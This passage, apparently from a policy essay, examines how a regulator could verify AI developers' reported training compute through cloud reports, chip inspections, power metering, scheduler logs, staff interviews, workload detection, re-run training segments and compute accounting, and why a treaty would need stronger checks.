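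The provider should have to record the customer's legal name, its owners, the sites it uses and its chip-hours. The owners matter most, because a developer could rent through several subsidiaries or split its work among providers so that none of them sees a large customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis in which a developer divides a training run as large as that of BLOOM, an open language model, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share information to catch this, as banks do to detect fraud. It seems simpler for every provider to report to one regulator, which can total the chip-hours by owner without making competitors exchange customer lists.

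A company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to these companies too, so that Google or Meta couldn't claim an exemption by calling its compute use internal. That would close the legal gap, but the figures would still come from the company itself.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the racks, and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the company's list. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors learn the size and layout of the site but don't need to see any model.

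Companies can also deceive inspectors with fake hardware. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced servers with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A developer could use replicas to hide that it had moved real chips to a site the regulator doesn't know about. Inspectors should check that sampled machines work and verify each sampled chip's identity through the secret key its manufacturer built into it, which a replica with a copied label would lack.

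Video inspections cost less than visits. An auditor can tell staff which rack to open and ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now fake a live video feed, so video makes more sense as a follow-up to a visit than as a replacement.

### Electricity

An AI chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts. The usual public figures for xAI's Colossus site, about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, give this ratio. A regulator can divide a site's power by 1.5 kilowatts to estimate how many chips are running there, although newer chips draw more and need a higher figure.

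The power bills come from a utility, which has little reason to lie for the developer. A site that generates its own power would need a meter that the regulator controls. Regulators can also use power data to check a particular run. Run A's 25,000 chips should have drawn about 37.5 megawatts for 83 days. If the site averaged only 20 megawatts, the company either used fewer chips or did part of the work elsewhere.

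Total power use doesn't separate training from serving customers, or from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

### Job logs and staff interviews

A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its logs record which chips worked on each job and for how long, and they cover all jobs, not just the declared runs, so they are probably the most useful single record. They are also sensitive, because a full set would show how many experiments the company tried, which ones it repeated and how efficiently it uses its chips. Inspectors could read the logs on the company's premises and take away only the totals.

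The company keeps these logs itself, so it could edit them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. In a simple version, the company would send the regulator a hash of each day's log, which is a short digital fingerprint of the file. If the company later changed an entry, the fingerprint would no longer match. Someone could still write a false entry on the day, so the regulator would also have to compare the logs with cloud bills and electricity meters.

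Staff can explain what is missing from the logs. An engineer who submitted a job called "serving test 14" knows whether it was actually a training run. Interviewers can ask several people the same questions separately and compare their answers with the records. Interviews also help check the developer's account of its governance, because staff know whether a committee made a decision or just approved one the chief executive had already made.

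*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, including for checking claims about a developer's practices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. That suggests interviews will be better at detecting hidden training runs than false accounts of governance, since a large run involves many engineers, while only five people may know what a release committee discussed.

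### Telling training from other work

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive at random.

Software can look for these patterns in readings that the chips already produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 98.2 percent accuracy in telling training from other work on Nvidia chips. But a company that wants to cheat controls the software that reports the readings, and it can also disguise its training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that accuracy with these readings fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

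Sensors outside the chip avoid the second problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to an AI chip. Software learned the pattern of declared, permitted work and then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds.

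The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. A regulator would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many chips. The method also fails without warning if the company secretly trains a model while the software is still learning what normal work looks like.

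Kimpson and colleagues tried using one power meter for a whole data centre instead of a sensor on every chip. If the company did not try to hide its training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Each test covered five minutes, so a site that did no large-scale training would still set off about three false alarms a day. The power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a regular cycle could look like training.

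A good counting rule would include the compute used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and to make synthetic data. Both are physically almost the same as answering customers, so even a sensor that classified physical workloads perfectly would probably record much of both as serving. Classification is therefore better suited to finding hidden pretraining than to checking a compute total. Detailed sensor readings also need protection, because researchers have reconstructed parts of a model's design from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

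### Re-running part of a training run

Re-running part of the training gives the most direct evidence about a declared run. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the state of the training software. A checker can load one, train on the same data in the same order, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.

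*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, does this for a small sample of the work:

1. The scientist divides the run into short segments and saves the starting point, the order of the data and the end point of each.
2. After each full pass through the data, the scientist publishes a single hash that covers all the segments in it.
3. A random number that didn't exist until then determines which segments to check.
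4. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest to save storage.
5. The checker re-runs them and compares the gap between the two end points with how far the model moved during the segment.

Nobody can predict the sample, so a cheat can't prepare only the segments that the checker will pick. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the checker picks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

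1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If run A had 10,000 segments, 60 would be 0.6 percent of the run, or 300,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do that work in about 12 days. If only 1 percent of the segments were false, the same chance would take about 300 checks.

*SciCheck* would need changes for large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once. A regulator would want a hash every few days instead of after each full pass through the training data.

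Re-running training segments also shows how fast the chips work, so a company can't easily blame poor utilisation for missing chip-hours. Missing training would also show up, because each segment should start where the previous one ended. But a company could claim that it started with somebody else's half-trained model, and the regulator would have to check that separately.

The checker needs the code, the data and the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the check in a data centre that both sides trust. A domestic regulator could instead supervise while the company re-runs segments of the training run on its own machines, though inspectors would have to make sure the machines weren't replaying stored results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no such scheme is yet ready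 for a frontier-scale run.

### Records signed by the hardware

The most ambitious idea is for the chips to produce trustworthy records themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. That processor could read everything going in and out of the chip, and would sign its records with a secret key that would be erased if somebody tried to open the case. The devices could pool their records to prove that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. This would suit a disclosure law that lets companies publish a range.

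Nobody appears to have built a working chip counter that its owner can't interfere with. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but these counters are meant for debugging and aren't secure against the owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years before enough chips have them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A disclosure law passed in the next few years shouldn't depend on secure counters.

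### Compute accounting with one invented fleet

Compute accounting compares a company's declared uses of its chips with the most those chips could have done. Suppose another company runs 100,000 chips all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is 876 million chip-hours.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 210 |
| Experiments | 190 |
| Serving customers | 380 |
| Repairs, failures and idle time | 60 |
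| **Declared total** | **840** |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **36** |

If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and works at 40 percent utilisation, the remainder could have produced:

(36 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company could therefore have fitted half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run into about 4 percent of its fleet's time. To rule out a whole one, the regulator needs:

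unexplained chip-hours < threshold ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

At 40 percent utilisation the limit is 69 million chip-hours, so the company seems to pass easily. But a company with a secret run would have every reason to run it efficiently, and the limit shrinks quickly:

| Hidden run | Remainder that could hold 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the fleet's time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilisation | 69 million chip-hours | 7.9% |
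| 16-bit numbers, 60 percent utilisation | 46 million chip-hours | 5.3% |
| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, 60 percent utilisation | 23 million chip-hours | 2.6% |

On the strictest assumption, the company's 36 million unexplained chip-hours could have been enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator should ask the company to explain at least 13 million of those chip-hours.

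Larger companies are harder to check. For a company with a million chips, the strictest limit falls to 0.26 percent of the fleet's time, and records of repairs and idle time are unlikely to be that accurate. Google DeepMind's fleet is probably at least that large, so compute accounting there is unlikely to rule out a hidden training run just above 10²⁶.

The regulator could still rule out a much bigger run. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 6.6 percent of a million-chip fleet's time, even on the strictest assumption. The regulator could therefore test smaller developers against the legal threshold and the biggest developers against a fraction of the largest known run.

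Electricity use provides a second check on the size of the fleet. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts at full load. If metered power averaged 165 megawatts, the extra 15 could run 10,000 undeclared chips, which could produce about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. Power is much less useful for explaining the 36 million chip-hours. If an idle chip and its equipment draw half a kilowatt, using those hours for training would have added 36 gigawatt-hours. That is less than 3 percent of the site's 1,314 gigawatt-hours at full load, and ordinary differences in power use between jobs could hide it.

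### Where the accounting can go wrong

A company can hide a training run by overstating its other computing work as well as by leaving chip-hours undeclared. If the invented company overstated its work for customers by 38 million chip-hours, a tenth of the declared figure, the true remainder would be 74 million chip-hours, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run even at 40 percent utilisation. The regulator should compare the hours declared for serving customers with the number of tokens billed to them.

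Uncertainty about utilisation could also let a company hide compute. At 40 percent utilisation, the 210 million chip-hours for training imply about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips actually ran at 50 percent, the same training took only 168 million chip-hours, which leaves 42 million for other work. The scheduler logs might not reveal this if the company recorded all 210 million under the declared runs, but re-running a short segment of the training would.

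False claims about recomputation can also hide a run. If the company said it had repeated every forward pass, that would explain why its chips performed about 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training that counts as 3.0 × 10²⁶. If it hadn't repeated any, it could have used the other 10²⁶ for a secret run. Inspectors therefore need to see at least the part of the training code that shows whether operations are repeated.

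These calculations all start with a list of chips, so they don't account for chips missing from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site, but they don't show who uses it. Training spread over many sites is also harder to detect than training at one site.

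Foreign sites are a more ordinary source of the same gap. If the hypothetical company had another 30,000 chips abroad and reported only its domestic chips, it would leave out 263 million chip-hours, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law should require one account for the whole corporate group, and domestic chip sellers should report what they deliver to the group anywhere in the world.

The regulator could check the location of some foreign chips remotely. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version. The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, and someone who controls the network might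 fake the delay. The regulator could also name a few serial numbers at random and give the company a day or two to hand those chips in at an embassy. Data centres already replace some failed chips every year, so removing a few more wouldn't disrupt them much.

### The smallest set for a domestic duty

A company that wants to lie about its compute will choose the lie that is hardest to detect. Spending heavily on re-running declared training would achieve little if the company could rent 30,000 chips abroad unnoticed. The minimum set of checks proposed below therefore puts most of the effort into establishing which chips each company has.

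The regulator would need these **records**:

- a list of every AI chip the group owns or rents, with its site and dates of use
- sales and rental reports that chip sellers and cloud providers send directly to the regulator
- monthly electricity figures for each large site, from the utility or a sealed meter
- scheduler logs, with a daily hash
- a hash of each registered run's checkpoints every few days, and a few complete checkpoints that the company keeps
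- committee minutes, deployment logs and outside evaluators' reports for the governance account.

Inspectors would visit a sample of sites each year, sometimes without notice. They would read the logs on the premises and interview staff in private. They would supervise a re-run of a short segment of training only if the other records disagreed or a reported total was close to the threshold. The regulator would not need to take away weights or training data.

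Perhaps 20 staff could do this for 15 developers, but that number is a guess, and a single company with a million chips could occupy half of them. If a team of four spent six weeks on each company, the basic checks would take 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time people. The rest would analyse the reports from sellers and cloud providers, check the governance accounts, and investigate discrepancies. The staff would need to include data-centre engineers, forensic accountants, experienced interviewers and at least three or four people who have worked on large training runs.

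Each year, the regulator would start by comparing the reported compute with the developer's chips, power use and records. An unexplained gap could mean a hidden training run, but it could also come from a broken cooling system or sloppy records. The regulator would first ask for an explanation, then examine the logs for the weeks in question, and visit the site if the explanation didn't fit. Most discrepancies would probably be resolved by correcting the records.

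These checks would miss some violations. A developer with loyal staff and false logs could hide a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP in a very large fleet. It would have much more trouble hiding a frontier run, because the chips, electricity and people would have to appear elsewhere in the records.

### Why a treaty would need more

A domestic regulator can rely on people the developer doesn't control. The utility sends honest bills, the cloud company wants to obey the law, and an engineer who exposes a false figure can sue if the developer retaliates. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat could be a government. It could jail the engineer, put the chips on a military base, and order the utility to change the bills. The inspectors would also come from a rival country, which the host would suspect of trying to steal its models.

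*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore looks for evidence that even a determined government couldn't fake. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and monitoring by intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical inspections could often replace missing technology, but only if governments gave foreign inspectors extensive access.

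A treaty would also require faster detection of violations than a domestic disclosure law. A domestic regulator that discovers an unreported training run a year late can still correct the register and punish the company, but a country that takes that long to learn that its rival broke a limit on training may already have lost whatever the limit was meant to protect.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud records and know-your-customer checks as strong choices for domestic rules, and both are ready or nearly ready. It describes cloud records as having little use for a treaty. Several methods it recommends for treaties, including tamper-resistant counters on the chips, would take at least six to eight years to develop and install widely.
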